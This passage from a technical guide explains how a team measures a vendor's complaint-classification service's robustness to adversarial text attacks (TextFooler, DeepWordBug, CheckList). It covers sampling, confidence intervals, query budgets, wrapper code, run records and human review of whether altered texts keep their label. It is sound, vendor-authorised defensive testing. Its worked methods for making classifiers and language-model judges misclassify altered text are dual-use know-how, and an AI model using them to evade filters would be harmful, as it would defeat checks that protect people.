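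Two people then label each message without seeing the service's answer. If the team copied its labels from the service, clean accuracy would be 100% however many mistakes the service made. The two people discuss any message they label differently. If they still can't agree, they drop it, and they record how many they dropped. Unclear messages are probably easier to attack, so dropping them tends to raise the score.

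How many messages are enough depends on how precise the score has to be. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around the measured figure. If the team drew many test sets from the same traffic and attacked each in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the figure for the traffic as a whole. The Wilson interval is a good choice because it behaves sensibly even with small samples. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ messages held, it runs between

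$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Messages | Held under attack | Measured accuracy under attack | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 60% | 31.3% to 83.2% |
| 100 | 55 | 55% | 45.2% to 64.4% |
| 500 | 276 | 55.2% | 50.8% to 59.5% |
| 2,000 | 1,104 | 55.2% | 53.0% to 57.4% |

Ten messages are enough to check that the software runs, but too few to give a useful score. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many messages, so 500 is a reasonable compromise for a first measurement. The interval accounts only for random variation in which messages were sampled. A weak attack, or altered texts that no longer mean the same thing, can cause much larger errors in the score, and adding messages doesn't fix either problem.

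Rare labels need extra care. If only one message in ten is a complaint, a random draw of 500 contains about 50 complaints. Should 27 of those hold, the interval for complaints alone runs from 40.4% to 67.0%. The team can draw 250 complaints and 250 other messages instead, but then has to weight the results to describe its traffic. Suppose 100 of the complaints and 176 of the others hold. The plain total is still 276 out of 500, or 55.2%, while the figure for traffic with one complaint in ten is

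$$0.1 \times \frac{100}{250} + 0.9 \times \frac{176}{250} = 67.4\%.$$

With such a draw, the separate figures (40% for complaints and 70.4% for the rest) are more useful than either total. The Wilson formula applies to each, but not directly to the weighted figure. The rest of the example assumes a simple random draw.

Finally, the team numbers the messages, shuffles the list once, and saves it as a file called the frozen test set. The team saves a checksum with it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The team also labels 50 other messages for trials, so that nobody adjusts the settings using the messages that produce the score.

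### Attacks, limits and budget

Two or three attacks are enough if they make different kinds of changes. For the complaint service, a team could use TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, DeepWordBug, which makes typo-like changes, and CheckList, which changes names, numbers and contractions. TextFooler, A2T and PWWS would be a worse choice because all three replace words with near-synonyms. According to PyPI's table of recipes, TextFooler, DeepWordBug and CheckList all use the same greedy search guided by a ranking of the words. If the ranking fails on this service, all three will probably find too few adversarial examples. The random altered copies described earlier don't depend on the ranking, so testing them is a useful extra check that takes about 2,300 queries.

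The team takes the perturbation limit from the page on who might alter messages. Here an attack may change at most one word in five, and the altered message must also pass the recipe's own checks on meaning or spelling.

The query budget sets the maximum cost. With 460 correctly classified messages and 200 queries each, one attack can use at most

$$460 \times 200 = 92{,}000 \text{ queries}.$$

Checking the unaltered messages takes another 500 queries, which brings the maximum to 92,500. TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* doesn't specify whether that first check counts towards the 200-query budget, or whether answers TextAttack has already stored do, so a safe estimate assumes that neither does. At five requests per second, the attack would take just over five hours. At an invented price of $1 per thousand requests, it would cost about $92. Three attacks could use up to 277,500 queries,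 which is why the team requests 300,000 in its letter to the vendor.

A budget of 200 queries suits only short messages. On a 200-word message, TextFooler would use the whole budget just ranking the words, and the message would count as robust. The budget should be several times the number of words in a typical message. The team can give longer messages a larger budget, but must then report them separately.

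### Connecting the service

TextAttack's `RemoteModelWrapper` connects a recipe to a web service. It sends each text in its own request and converts the reply into class scores, one for each label. By default, it puts the text in a field named `text` and looks for two scores named `negative` and `positive`. The team supplies two short functions to replace these with the vendor's names:

```python
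from textattack.models.wrappers import RemoteModelWrapper

def to_scores(reply):
    p = reply["complaint"]
    return [1 - p, p]      # label 0: not complaint, label 1: complaint

service = RemoteModelWrapper(
    SERVICE_URL,
    request_fn=lambda text: {"message": text},
    response_fn=to_scores)
```

If the first line fails, the installed release doesn't include the class, and the team needs the longer version below. It may need that version anyway. `RemoteModelWrapper` has no option for request headers, where many services require the customer's key. It waits ten seconds for each reply, never retries, and raises an error if the service returns any status except 200, the code for success. In the April 2024 version of TextAttack's run loop, any such error ends the whole run. One brief outage in 92,000 requests is quite likely, so a wrapper for a real service should retry:

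```python
import json, os, time
import requests
from textattack.models.wrappers import ModelWrapper

class ComplaintService(ModelWrapper):
    model = None           # there is no local model

    def ask(self, text):
        for wait in (1, 10, 60, 300):
            try:
                reply = requests.post(
                    os.environ["SERVICE_URL"],
                    json={"message": text},
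                    headers={"Authorization": os.environ["SERVICE_KEY"]},
                    timeout=30)
                if reply.status_code == 200:
                    return reply.json()["complaint"]
            except requests.RequestException:
                pass
            time.sleep(wait)
        raise RuntimeError("no answer from the service")

    def __call__(self, texts):
        rows = []
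        for text in texts:
            p = self.ask(text)
            with open("queries.jsonl", "a") as log:
                log.write(json.dumps([time.time(), text, p]) + "\n")
            rows.append([1 - p, p])
        return rows

service = ComplaintService()
```

The log file holds every text that got an answer, with its score and the time. Its number of lines is the number of answers the run used, which may differ from TextAttack's count. If the service still doesn't answer after four attempts, the wrapper stops the run. If it instead returned a made-up score of 0 for "complaint", for example, every outage during an attack on a complaint would falsely count as a success.

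The scores in each row should add up to 1. If any row in a group of answers doesn't, TextAttack puts the whole group through softmax, a formula that converts any numbers into positive ones with a sum of 1. The predicted label stays the same, but the scores can become useless to the search. If the vendor returns percentages and a synonym lowers "complaint" from 91 to 74, softmax turns both scores into 1.00 to many decimal places, so TextFooler can't detect that the synonym helped. Rounding can also trigger softmax. Scores of 0.91, 0.05 and 0.03 add up to 0.99, and softmax turns the 0.91 into 0.54. The rows in another group might all add up to 1 and keep their original scores, so a comparison between the two groups would be wrong. Dividing each row by its sum before returning it prevents both problems.

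### When the service returns a label or free text

If the vendor can't switch on scores, TextFooler has almost no basis for ranking words, as described earlier. TextAttack's hard-label goal function doesn't solve this, because it still measures progress as one minus the output for the correct label, a value that stays at 0 until the label flips. The team needs a label-only attack, such as one of those in OpenAttack.

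The query budget matters for these attacks too. *TextHoaxer* argues that earlier label-only attacks assumed an unlimited number of queries. Many used a genetic search, which can produce poor adversarial examples when the budget is small.

A prompted language model may answer with "Complaint.", "This is a complaint" or a refusal. The team has to decide before the run how to turn such text into labels. Searching the answer for the word "complaint" won't work, because "not complaint" contains it. A stricter rule accepts only the two exact labels and puts everything else into a third column:

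```python
def to_row(answer):
    label = answer.strip().rstrip(".").lower()
    rows = {"not complaint": [1.0, 0.0, 0.0],
            "complaint":     [0.0, 1.0, 0.0]}
    return rows.get(label, [0.0, 0.0, 1.0])   # unusable answer
```

TextAttack counts an unusable answer as a successful attack, since it isn't the correct label. Whether the company should do the same depends on what its software does with an unusable answer. There is little harm if the software passes the message to a person, but if it treats the message as "not complaint", the company misses a complaint. Either way, the team should report unusable answers as a separate number.

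Some language-model services can return the probability of each possible next word, which the team can use to calculate scores. If "Complaint" has a probability of 0.60 and "Not" has 0.05, dividing each by their sum gives scores of 0.92 and 0.08. If the service doesn't return probabilities, the team could send each text ten times and use the share of "complaint" answers as the score, but this raises the maximum number of queries for one attack from 92,000 to 920,000. A label-only attack usually needs fewer queries.

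### Settings and a small trial

This script runs TextFooler on the frozen test set, where `messages` is a list of pairs such as `("The replacement part arrived broken", 1)`:

```python
from textattack import Attacker, AttackArgs
from textattack.attack_recipes import TextFoolerJin2019
from textattack.constraints.overlap import MaxWordsPerturbed
from textattack.datasets import Dataset

attack = TextFoolerJin2019.build(service)
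attack.constraints.append(MaxWordsPerturbed(max_percent=0.2))
print(attack)

args = AttackArgs(
    num_examples=-1, random_seed=765, query_budget=200,
    checkpoint_interval=20, checkpoint_dir="checkpoints",
    log_to_csv="textfooler.csv", csv_coloring_style="plain",
    log_summary_to_json="textfooler.json")

Attacker(attack, Dataset(messages), args).attack_dataset()
```

TextFooler's sentence check needs TensorFlow, which `pip install textattack[tensorflow]` installs. The `print` line lists the search method, goal, source of changes and every constraint, so the team can check whether its one-word-in-five rule is in force. The team should save this output.

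Several of TextAttack's defaults suit a demonstration better than a measurement:

| Setting | Default | Baseline | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `num_examples` | 10 | −1 | −1 means every message in the file |
| `random_seed` | 765 | 765 | Any fixed number will do |
| `query_budget` | No cap | 200 | Limits the cost per message |
| `checkpoint_interval` | None | 20 | Lets the team resume after an error |
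| `log_to_csv` | None | A file name | Keeps the result for each message |
| `csv_coloring_style` | `file` | `plain` | The default puts double square brackets around changed words |
| `shuffle` | Off | Off | The team has already shuffled the file |
| `parallel` | Off | Off | Needs a graphics processor and may exceed the agreed request rate |

The brackets are easy to overlook. If the team later copies altered messages from a file in the default style and sends them to the service, the brackets will be included and may change the service's output. The seed fixes TextAttack's own random choices, such as which letter DeepWordBug inserts, but does not control randomness in the vendor's service.

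The team should choose all its settings when it creates `AttackArgs`. TextAttack's `update_attack_args` function is meant to change them later, but in the April 2024 code a bug makes it store the new value under the wrong name. Someone who used it to set a query budget of 200 would get no cap and no warning.

Before the full run, the team attacks 20 of its trial messages, which takes at most about 4,000 queries. It then checks four things:

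1. The share of skipped messages is close to the service's usual error rate. If TextAttack skips most of them, the two scores are probably in the wrong order.
2. One unaltered message, sent 20 times, always gets the same score. If the label itself varies, the team has to decide how often an error must recur before it counts.
3. The altered messages differ from the originals in ways that the limit allows. A quick read is enough for now, although the baseline will need a proper human review.
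4. Most unsuccessful attacks end before the budget runs out. If they don't, the team should consider a larger budget.

The team can change the settings as often as it likes during the trial, but keeps them fixed during the full run. If it has to change one then, it restarts the run from the first message.

If an error still interrupts the full run, `Attacker.from_checkpoint` can resume it from the last save, provided the team rebuilds the same attack and loads the same file. With a checkpoint every 20 messages, an interruption loses at most 20 messages' work. TextAttack does not save checkpoints if it has shuffled the dataset itself, which is another reason to shuffle the file beforehand.

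### Reading the counts

TextAttack's report on the complaint service would list 184 successful attacks, 276 failed attacks and 40 skipped messages. An attack fails when it can't make the service misclassify the message. TextAttack skips messages that the service already misclassifies.

A TextAttack tutorial attacks a simple film-review model with PWWS, using the default of ten reviews. Four attacks succeeded, one failed and TextAttack skipped five reviews, so accuracy under attack was 10% and the attack success rate was 80%. The Wilson interval is 1.8% to 40.4% for the accuracy and 37.6% to 96.4% for the success rate. These intervals are too wide to show much about the model's robustness, so the tutorial is mainly useful as a demonstration of the software.

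A less obvious flaw in the tutorial run is that all ten reviews were favourable. The model wrongly classified five of them as negative. The tutorial's code specifies a shuffled dataset, but the shuffle probably had no effect. If half the reviews in the set are favourable, a random draw of ten would be all favourable only about once in 1,000 tries. TextAttack takes inputs in file order by default, so if a file lists all its negative reviews first, a short trial will include only negative reviews.

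TextAttack skips messages that the service already gets wrong, but counts them towards `num_examples`. If the team asks for 100 messages and the service gets 8 wrong, TextAttack attacks only 92. Setting `attack_n` to true makes TextAttack replace each skipped message until it has attacked 100. For a baseline, it is better to run the whole file, in which case the setting makes no difference.

An attack may fail because it has tried every change the limit allows or because it has run out of queries. The team can tell which from the number of queries for each message, which TextAttack writes to the CSV file. If 61 of the 276 failures stopped at 200 queries, a larger query budget might turn some of them into errors, but the attack would still fail on the other 215 with any budget. The team should report the 61 alongside the score.

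The team should also resend each of the 184 successful messages once after the run to see whether the errors recur. For a service whose answers vary, the team might send each message five times and count it as an error if at least three answers are wrong. The team should choose this rule before looking at the results.

### Combining the attacks

A message counts as held only if it survives every attack. Suppose DeepWordBug causes errors on 120 of the 460 messages, including 35 that TextFooler failed on, and CheckList causes errors on 9, including 3 that both of the others failed on:

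| Attack | Messages with an error | Messages held | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 184 | 276 | 55.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 120 | 340 | 68.0% |
| CheckList | 9 | 451 | 90.2% |
| All three combined | 222 | 238 | 47.6% |

The Wilson interval for the combined figure runs from 43.3% to 52.0%. Averaging the three accuracies would give 71.1%, but this doesn't represent a realistic attacker, since someone who can swap synonyms can also make typos. Adding a fourth attack can only lower the combined figure or leave it unchanged, whereas a useless one would raise the average.

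To combine the results, the team matches the CSV files by message and marks each message that at least one attack caused the classifier to mislabel. Image teams that work in PyTorch can use the ready-made "worst-case success rate" over several attack runs, which is included in the SecML-Torch library's *secmlt.metrics package*.

If queries are expensive, the team can run the attacks in sequence and give each one only the messages on which every earlier attack failed, as AutoAttack does with images. DeepWordBug would then attack 276 messages and CheckList 241, which lowers the maximum for the three attacks from 276,000 queries to 195,400, not counting the first checks. The combined figure would be the same if the attacks and the service gave repeatable results, but the team would no longer know how DeepWordBug does on all 460 messages. For a baseline, running every attack in full is worth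 the extra queries, because a later change may affect typos and synonyms differently.

The combined figure depends on which attacks the team chose, so a report should name them and state their limits, as in "The classifier still labelled 47.6% of 500 messages correctly when attacked with TextFooler, DeepWordBug and CheckList, with at most one word in five changed and 200 queries per attack".

### The run record

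The run record is the saved list of versions, settings, seeds, data and outputs that somebody else would need to repeat the measurement. The team fills in one record for each attack during the run, because details such as the vendor's model version may be impossible to recover later. It should store the record with the frozen test set, the scripts, the CSV files and the query log, and restrict access if the messages contain customers' personal details. It should also keep a copy of the folder where TextAttack stores its downloads (`~/.cache/textattack` by default), because the folder includes TextFooler's word vectors and different vectors would produce different synonyms.

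| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Baseline; main worry is dealers hiding complaints |
| Permission | Vendor's email of 5 October 2026; at most 300,000 requests, five per second |
| Dates and times | 12 October 2026, 09:10 to 14:25 |
| Service | Test account; model version as the vendor gave it; "complaint" when the score is above 0.5 |
| Access | Scores, rounded to two decimals |
| Test set | `messages_v1.csv`, 500 messages from July to September 2026, random draw, 14 unclear messages dropped; checksum |
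| Labels | 0 = not complaint, 1 = complaint; two people, without seeing the service's answers |
| Software | TextAttack 0.3.11; full list of package versions in `packages.txt`; wrapper and script files with checksums |
| Attack | TextFooler; printout of all its parts in `attack.txt` |
| Perturbation limit | One word in five, plus the recipe's own checks |
| Settings | Seed 765; 200 queries per message; no shuffling; one request at a time |
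| Counts | 184 successful, 276 failed (61 at the query cap), 40 skipped |
| Scores | Clean accuracy 92%; accuracy under attack 55.2% (95% interval 50.8% to 59.5%) |
| Errors by correct label | Missed complaints and false complaints, each with the number attacked |
| Queries | 58,214 answers in the log |
| Repeat check | How many of the 184 errors recurred when sent again |
| Interruptions | One, at message 312; resumed from the checkpoint at 300 |
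| Reference model | Result of the same attack on a fixed local model |
| Human review | How many altered messages reviewers read, and how many kept their correct label |
| Combined result | 238 of 500 held against all three attacks (47.6%) |
| Person responsible | Name, and where the files are |

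## Do the altered texts still mean the same thing?

The 55.2% figure counts all 184 of TextFooler's successes as errors by the complaint service, but some may not be errors. A success is valid only if a person reading the altered message would still give it the original label. Otherwise, the service's new answer may be right.

### What the automatic checks let through

TextAttack has no way of knowing whether a message is still a complaint. Its constraints mostly measure similarity between vectors, and the examples on TextAttack's own package page show how badly that can go. One tool there swaps words for neighbours in the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, and accepts only neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8:

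| Original | Altered |
|---|---|
| take care of my cat offers a refreshingly different slice of asian cinema | take care of my cat offerings a pleasantly several slice of asia cinema |
| it's a mystery how the movie could be released in this condition | it's a enigma how the film wo be releases in this condition |
| What I cannot create, I do not understand. | What I notable create, I do not understand. |

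The third sentence has lost a negation. These examples come from TextAttack's augmentation tool rather than an attack, and TextFooler's part-of-speech and sentence checks would probably reject some of the swaps. But TextFooler's word check is looser. The version researchers usually test accepts a similarity of 0.5.

Synonym lists fail for a different reason. Attacks that use the WordNet dictionary ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses, as Chiang and Lee (2022) point out in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* "Part" can also mean an actor's role, so such an attack could change "The replacement part arrived broken" to "The replacement role arrived broken". Chiang and Lee found the usual meaning and grammar constraints "highly insufficient" for catching bad swaps.

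Filtering by similarity score also rejects texts that would serve an attacker well. *From Insight to Exploit* includes a spam message that a language model rewrote to suit the spammer's aims, and reports that the rewrite scored only 0.287 for similarity to the original. The score comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler also uses.

When TextFooler succeeds with a nonsensical message, the fault may lie in the sentence encoder that accepted it. Morris (2020) makes this argument in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* and objects that researchers had blamed every such case on the classifier under attack. TextAttack's developers give a similar warning in *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints*, asking users to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of quality and to set thresholds from human judgements.

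### The 2020 re-evaluation

That advice is based on a 2020 study by Morris and colleagues, who asked people to read texts produced by two well-known attacks. They ran TextFooler against BERT and GeneticAttack against an LSTM. Both attacks swap synonyms, but GeneticAttack uses a genetic search. Jin and colleagues had claimed that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label a person would give.

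For each combination of attack and dataset, Morris and colleagues drew 100 successful examples at random and had ten crowd workers rate each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, in random order, with the differences highlighted. They rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70.

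They also ran LanguageTool, a grammar checker, on all the successful attacks. According to the paper's abstract, 38% of the alterations introduced grammatical errors. The body gives separate figures of 50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack. In another test, workers guessed whether short film reviews were real or computer-altered and were right 69.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

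The researchers then built a stricter TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, thresholds they had chosen from further human ratings, and rejected any change that added a grammatical error. The attacks were again on BERT:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
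| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on all three datasets and on two datasets of sentence pairs. The word threshold caused most of the drop. Removing it raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker added less than two points.

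A threshold of 0.9 rejects good synonyms along with bad ones, as Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) object in *BERT is Robust!*, so the drop doesn't show that five in six of the original successes were invalid. The 2020 figures can't separate the effect of rejecting good synonyms from that of rejecting bad ones, but they do show that most of TextFooler's published success depended on swaps that a careful reader might dispute.

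### Later human studies

Later studies reached very different figures for the same attack. Hauser and colleagues showed crowd workers single-word swaps with a little surrounding text. For TextFooler, only 24% of swaps scored above "somewhat agree" for preserving meaning. An attack usually makes several swaps, and they counted it as valid only if every swap passed. If each swap independently has a 24% chance of passing, two both pass about 6% of the time and three about 1% of the time. Averaging over the number of words TextFooler actually changed, they estimated that about 4% of its successes were valid. The estimate for BAE was about 1%, even though that attack requires high sentence similarity.

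In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews as positive or negative. The researchers altered reviews with nine of TextAttack's word-based attacks at their default settings. People gave the original label to 85.9% of TextFooler's altered reviews.

Most of the gap between 4% and 86% probably comes from asking different questions, one about the label and the other about meaning. "The replacement vehicle arrived broken" does not mean the same as "The replacement part arrived broken", but both are complaints. A team that measures a classifier should ask whether the label still applies, because an adversarial example has to preserve it. Asking whether the meaning is the same is a much harder test, and a team that uses it should report it under a separate name.

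Dyrmishi and colleagues mixed original reviews in with the altered ones, and people gave the expected label to only 88.8% of the originals. TextFooler's 85.9% is nearly as good. For BAE and CLARE, which both take replacements from a language model, the figure was 55.4%, hardly better than guessing between two labels. The average over all nine attacks was 71.9%.

Capping the number of changed words doesn't ensure that a text keeps its meaning. In the same study, the share of words changed had no measurable effect on whether people gave the original label, although larger changes made the text less clear. The complaint team's limit of one word in five is still useful for comparing attacks, but it can't replace a review.

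Changing a text is more likely to change its correct label in some tasks than in film reviews. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks, most of which involve comparing two sentences. Only about 10% of the generated examples kept their original label according to at least four out of five annotators. That threshold is strict, and changing one word in a sentence pair can easily change the correct answer. Classifying complaints is closer to judging reviews, but a film-review study still can't establish the percentage for complaints.

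### Can a language model do the reading?

Human review is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. Guo and colleagues had volunteers judge film reviews altered by LBA and four other label-only attacks, and had GPT-4o label texts from the same five attacks. For every attack, on both short and long reviews, GPT-4o gave the original label at a rate within five percentage points of the volunteers' rate.

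Although the averages are close, GPT-4o and the volunteers may not have accepted the same texts. Guo and colleagues don't report a text-by-text comparison, and the two checks used texts from attacks with different query budgets.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, compared a language model's individual judgements with those of two human annotators. They reworded questions to attack systems that answer from supplied documents, and the model judged whether the original and reworded questions implied each other. They measured agreement on 150 examples with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one annotator and 0.639 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.634.

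This is good evidence that a language model can do about as well as one more human reader on a task of this kind. The human readers also disagreed with each other fairly often. But Sharma and colleagues judged whether questions were equivalent, so a judge of complaints would need its own check.

A model that judges altered texts by assigning labels is itself a classifier, so the same alteration may fool it. If it labels an altered complaint "not complaint", either the message is no longer a complaint or the judge has made the same mistake as the vendor's service. In the second case, the team would discard a successful attack and overestimate the service's robustness. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language-model judges against 15 attack methods because earlier work had shown that subtle changes could manipulate their verdicts. The risk of a shared mistake is greatest if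 the judge and the service run on the same underlying model.

A sensible compromise is to have people and the model judge the same sample, and to use the model for the rest only if it agrees with the people about as well as they agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets out a statistical test for making this decision. With only 184 successes to check, the complaint team doesn't need the model.

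### Reviewing the complaint service's successes

The team draws 100 of the 184 altered messages at random and mixes them with 50 unaltered messages that the service classified correctly. None of the 50 is the original of a sampled altered message, so no reviewer sees two versions of the same message. The reviewers should not have read the frozen test set, since anyone who remembers the original will read the altered text more generously.

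Two reviewers separately label each message "complaint", "not complaint" or "can't tell", seeing one message at a time and not knowing whether it has been altered or how the service classified it. An altered message is valid for a reviewer if they give it the original label. "Can't tell" counts as invalid, because a message nobody can understand has no clear correct answer for the service to miss.

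A team that also wants to know whether the meaning survived can ask people afterwards, showing them both versions in random order without saying which is the original. The question should be whether the change preserves the meaning, not whether the sentences are "similar". Morris and colleagues warn that people call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if they mean different things.

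Suppose the two reviewers judge the 100 altered messages like this:

| | Reviewer B: valid | Reviewer B: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: valid** | 58 | 8 |
| **Reviewer A: invalid** | 6 | 28 |

They agree on 86 messages. Reviewer A accepts 66% and reviewer B 64%, so two people who accepted messages at random at those rates would agree on

$$p_e = 0.66 \times 0.64 + 0.34 \times 0.36 = 54.5\%$$

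of them. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with that figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.545}{1 - 0.545} \approx 0.69.$$

The team should report both percent agreement and kappa, because kappa can be low even when agreement is high if nearly all the answers are the same. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), human reviewers and an automatic scorer agreed on at least 92% of attacks against GPT-5, but kappa was only 0.64 because more than 90% of the attacks had succeeded.

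Reviewers are unlikely to agree on every text. Annotators in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) agreed 75% of the time about meaning and 63% about how natural the language was. If the complaint reviewers agree much less often than 86%, their instructions probably need to be clearer, for instance about whether a polite request for a refund counts as a complaint.

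A third reviewer decides the 14 messages on which the first two disagree and accepts four, which brings the total to 62 valid messages. This amounts to a majority vote of three, the rule that *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) used. The team has to choose the rule in advance because it affects the result. Requiring both of the first two reviewers to accept would give 58 valid messages, and requiring only one would give 72.

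The reviewers' answers on the 50 unaltered messages show how far to trust their judgments of the altered ones. The team dropped unclear messages when it built the test set, so the reviewers should get nearly all 50 right. If they miss ten, many of their "invalid" verdicts on the altered messages may also be mistakes.

### Correcting the score

If 62 of the 100 reviewed successes are valid, about 114 of the 184 should be:

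$$184 \times \frac{62}{100} \approx 114.$$

The other 70 messages move back to the ones that held.

| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Successful alterations | 184 | about 114 |
| Attack success rate, correct inputs only | 184/460 = 40.0% | 114/460 = 24.8% |
| Accuracy under attack | 276/500 = 55.2% | 346/500 = 69.2% |

The review raised accuracy under attack by 14 points, more than the width of the earlier confidence interval (50.8% to 59.5%). The correction is itself uncertain: the Wilson interval for 62 out of 100 runs from 52.2% to 70.9%, which puts the corrected accuracy between about 66% and 73% for these 500 messages. That range is slightly too wide, because the sample covers more than half of the successful attacks. Reading the remaining 84 would remove the sampling uncertainty and is probably worth the extra hour or two.

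The team should also calculate the share of valid alterations separately for missed complaints and false complaints. Swapping one word can easily remove the grievance from a message, but an alteration rarely turns a neutral question into a complaint. Review may therefore reduce the number of missed complaints more than the number of false ones.

The combined figure for TextFooler, DeepWordBug and CheckList also needs to be checked for validity. A message counts as an error if at least one of the altered versions that the service misclassified is valid, so the reviewers have to read the successful alterations from all three attacks. For example, a message whose TextFooler version is nonsense still counts if the service also misclassified a version with a readable typo.

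### Why 69% may still be too high

The corrected figure counts the service as having withstood the attack on the 70 messages whose alterations were invalid. But the search ended early on those messages, because TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, before a reviewer has checked the result.

Suppose BAE attacks "The replacement part arrived broken" and starts by replacing "broken" with "safely". The service returns "not complaint", so the attack records a success and stops. A reviewer rightly rejects the altered text because it is no longer a complaint. But the attack stopped before changing "part" to "component", which would have caused the same misclassification and kept the complaint intact. Once the rejected success is removed from the count, this message is counted as robust when it isn't.

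Sharma and colleagues saw this effect in their results. At a similarity threshold of 0.75, their judge rejected 93.3% of the apparent successes, leaving a final success rate of 6.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 increased the final rate to 14.3%. The stricter search had fewer texts to choose from but found more valid ones because it stopped at fewer invalid ones. People can also find valid alterations. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human participants tried to flip a classifier's label by changing words and succeeded in about half of their attempts.

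If all 70 messages had a valid alteration within the limit, accuracy under attack would fall back to 55.2%. If half of them did, it would be 62.2%. Therefore, 69.2% is an upper bound, subject to the uncertainty of the review.

The team can tighten this estimate by attacking the 38 rejected messages again with a higher minimum word similarity. At 200 queries each, this takes at most 7,600 queries, which fits within the 300,000 that the vendor approved. If the second run produces new alterations for some of these messages and reviewers accept 12, the valid share rises from 62 to 74 in 100, or about 136 of the 184, and accuracy under attack falls to about 65%.

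Ideally the attack would check validity at every step, but no person can read tens of thousands of candidates, and even a language model is too slow for some searches. Sharma and colleagues used a fast similarity score during searches that generate thousands of candidates, and used the language-model judge only on the final texts.

### When clumsy text is good enough

Requiring altered texts to be grammatical can be too strict. A spammer needs the reader to see the offer and follow the link, but may not care whether the grammar is correct. If a team discards every successful attack that is ungrammatical, it will overrate its filter's robustness against spammers.

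Morris and colleagues accept that their own constraints won't suit every attack, and give the example of someone who shares a pirated document. The people who download it know that somebody has altered it and don't mind, as long as they can still read it. But a student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs the essay to be grammatical as well.

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that clumsy wording sometimes hurts the attacker. A phishing email in odd English, for example, may get past the filter but convince no one. Their participants thought that 60% of the altered reviews were computer-altered, compared with 21% of the originals. For phishing or fake news, it makes sense to also ask the people checking the texts whether each one seems computer-altered, and to count only those that pass for human writing.

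For the complaint service, it is enough to check whether the altered text still deserves the same label. A dealer who wants to bury a complaint doesn't need fluent text, and real customers write clumsily too, so "The replacement component arrive busted" is a valid attack. But a dealer who changes "broken" to "intact" has falsified the message, and no classifier could detect that from the text alone.

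## Did the model resist, or did the attack fail?

Human reviewers check the messages on which TextFooler succeeded. The 276 on which it failed need checking too, because a broken attack also produces failures. Suppose a bug in the team's wrapper sent the original message to the service every time, whatever TextFooler had changed. All 460 attacks would fail, and TextAttack would report an accuracy under attack of 92%, the same as clean accuracy, with no error message.

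A team would probably notice a total failure like this. A weak attack is harder to spot, because it still finds some errors and its score looks plausible. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) warned in the original *Foolbox* report that failed attacks could easily make a model look robust. They recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest successful change for each image, but this helps only if the attacks work.

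### The same attack in different libraries

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They tested them on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some with defences. The implementations mostly kept their default settings, and each could use up to 2,000 predictions and gradient computations combined per image. The paper reports 815 configurations in total, but its breakdown (510 for CIFAR-10 and 140 for ImageNet) adds up to 650.

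The benchmark's optimality score is the share of the area above the combined reference curve that an attack covers:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the model's clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the smallest limit at which the reference curve reaches zero. $A_{\text{attack}}$ and $A_{\text{best}}$ are the areas under the two curves up to $\varepsilon_0$. An attack's overall score is the average of its scores on the models.

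Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 90%, and the reference curve falls in a straight line to zero at a limit of 10/255. With the limit measured in units of 1/255, $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9 and $A_{\text{best}}$ is 4.5. A weaker attack whose curve falls in a straight line to 18% at the same limit has an area of 5.4, so its optimality is $3.6/4.5 = 80\%$. A team that ran only this attack at 10/255 would report a robust accuracy of 18%, although the reference curve shows that it is 0%.

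The benchmark's best-known result concerns APGD, the main component of AutoAttack. In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues report that its optimality on CIFAR-10 drops from 90.9% in AdvLib to 26% in ART, without naming the type of limit. The benchmark paper shows that these figures apply to a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, which few teams use. It also credits the 90.9% to the inventors' code. AdvLib's scores on the five models average only about 81%. ART does much better under the other two limits:

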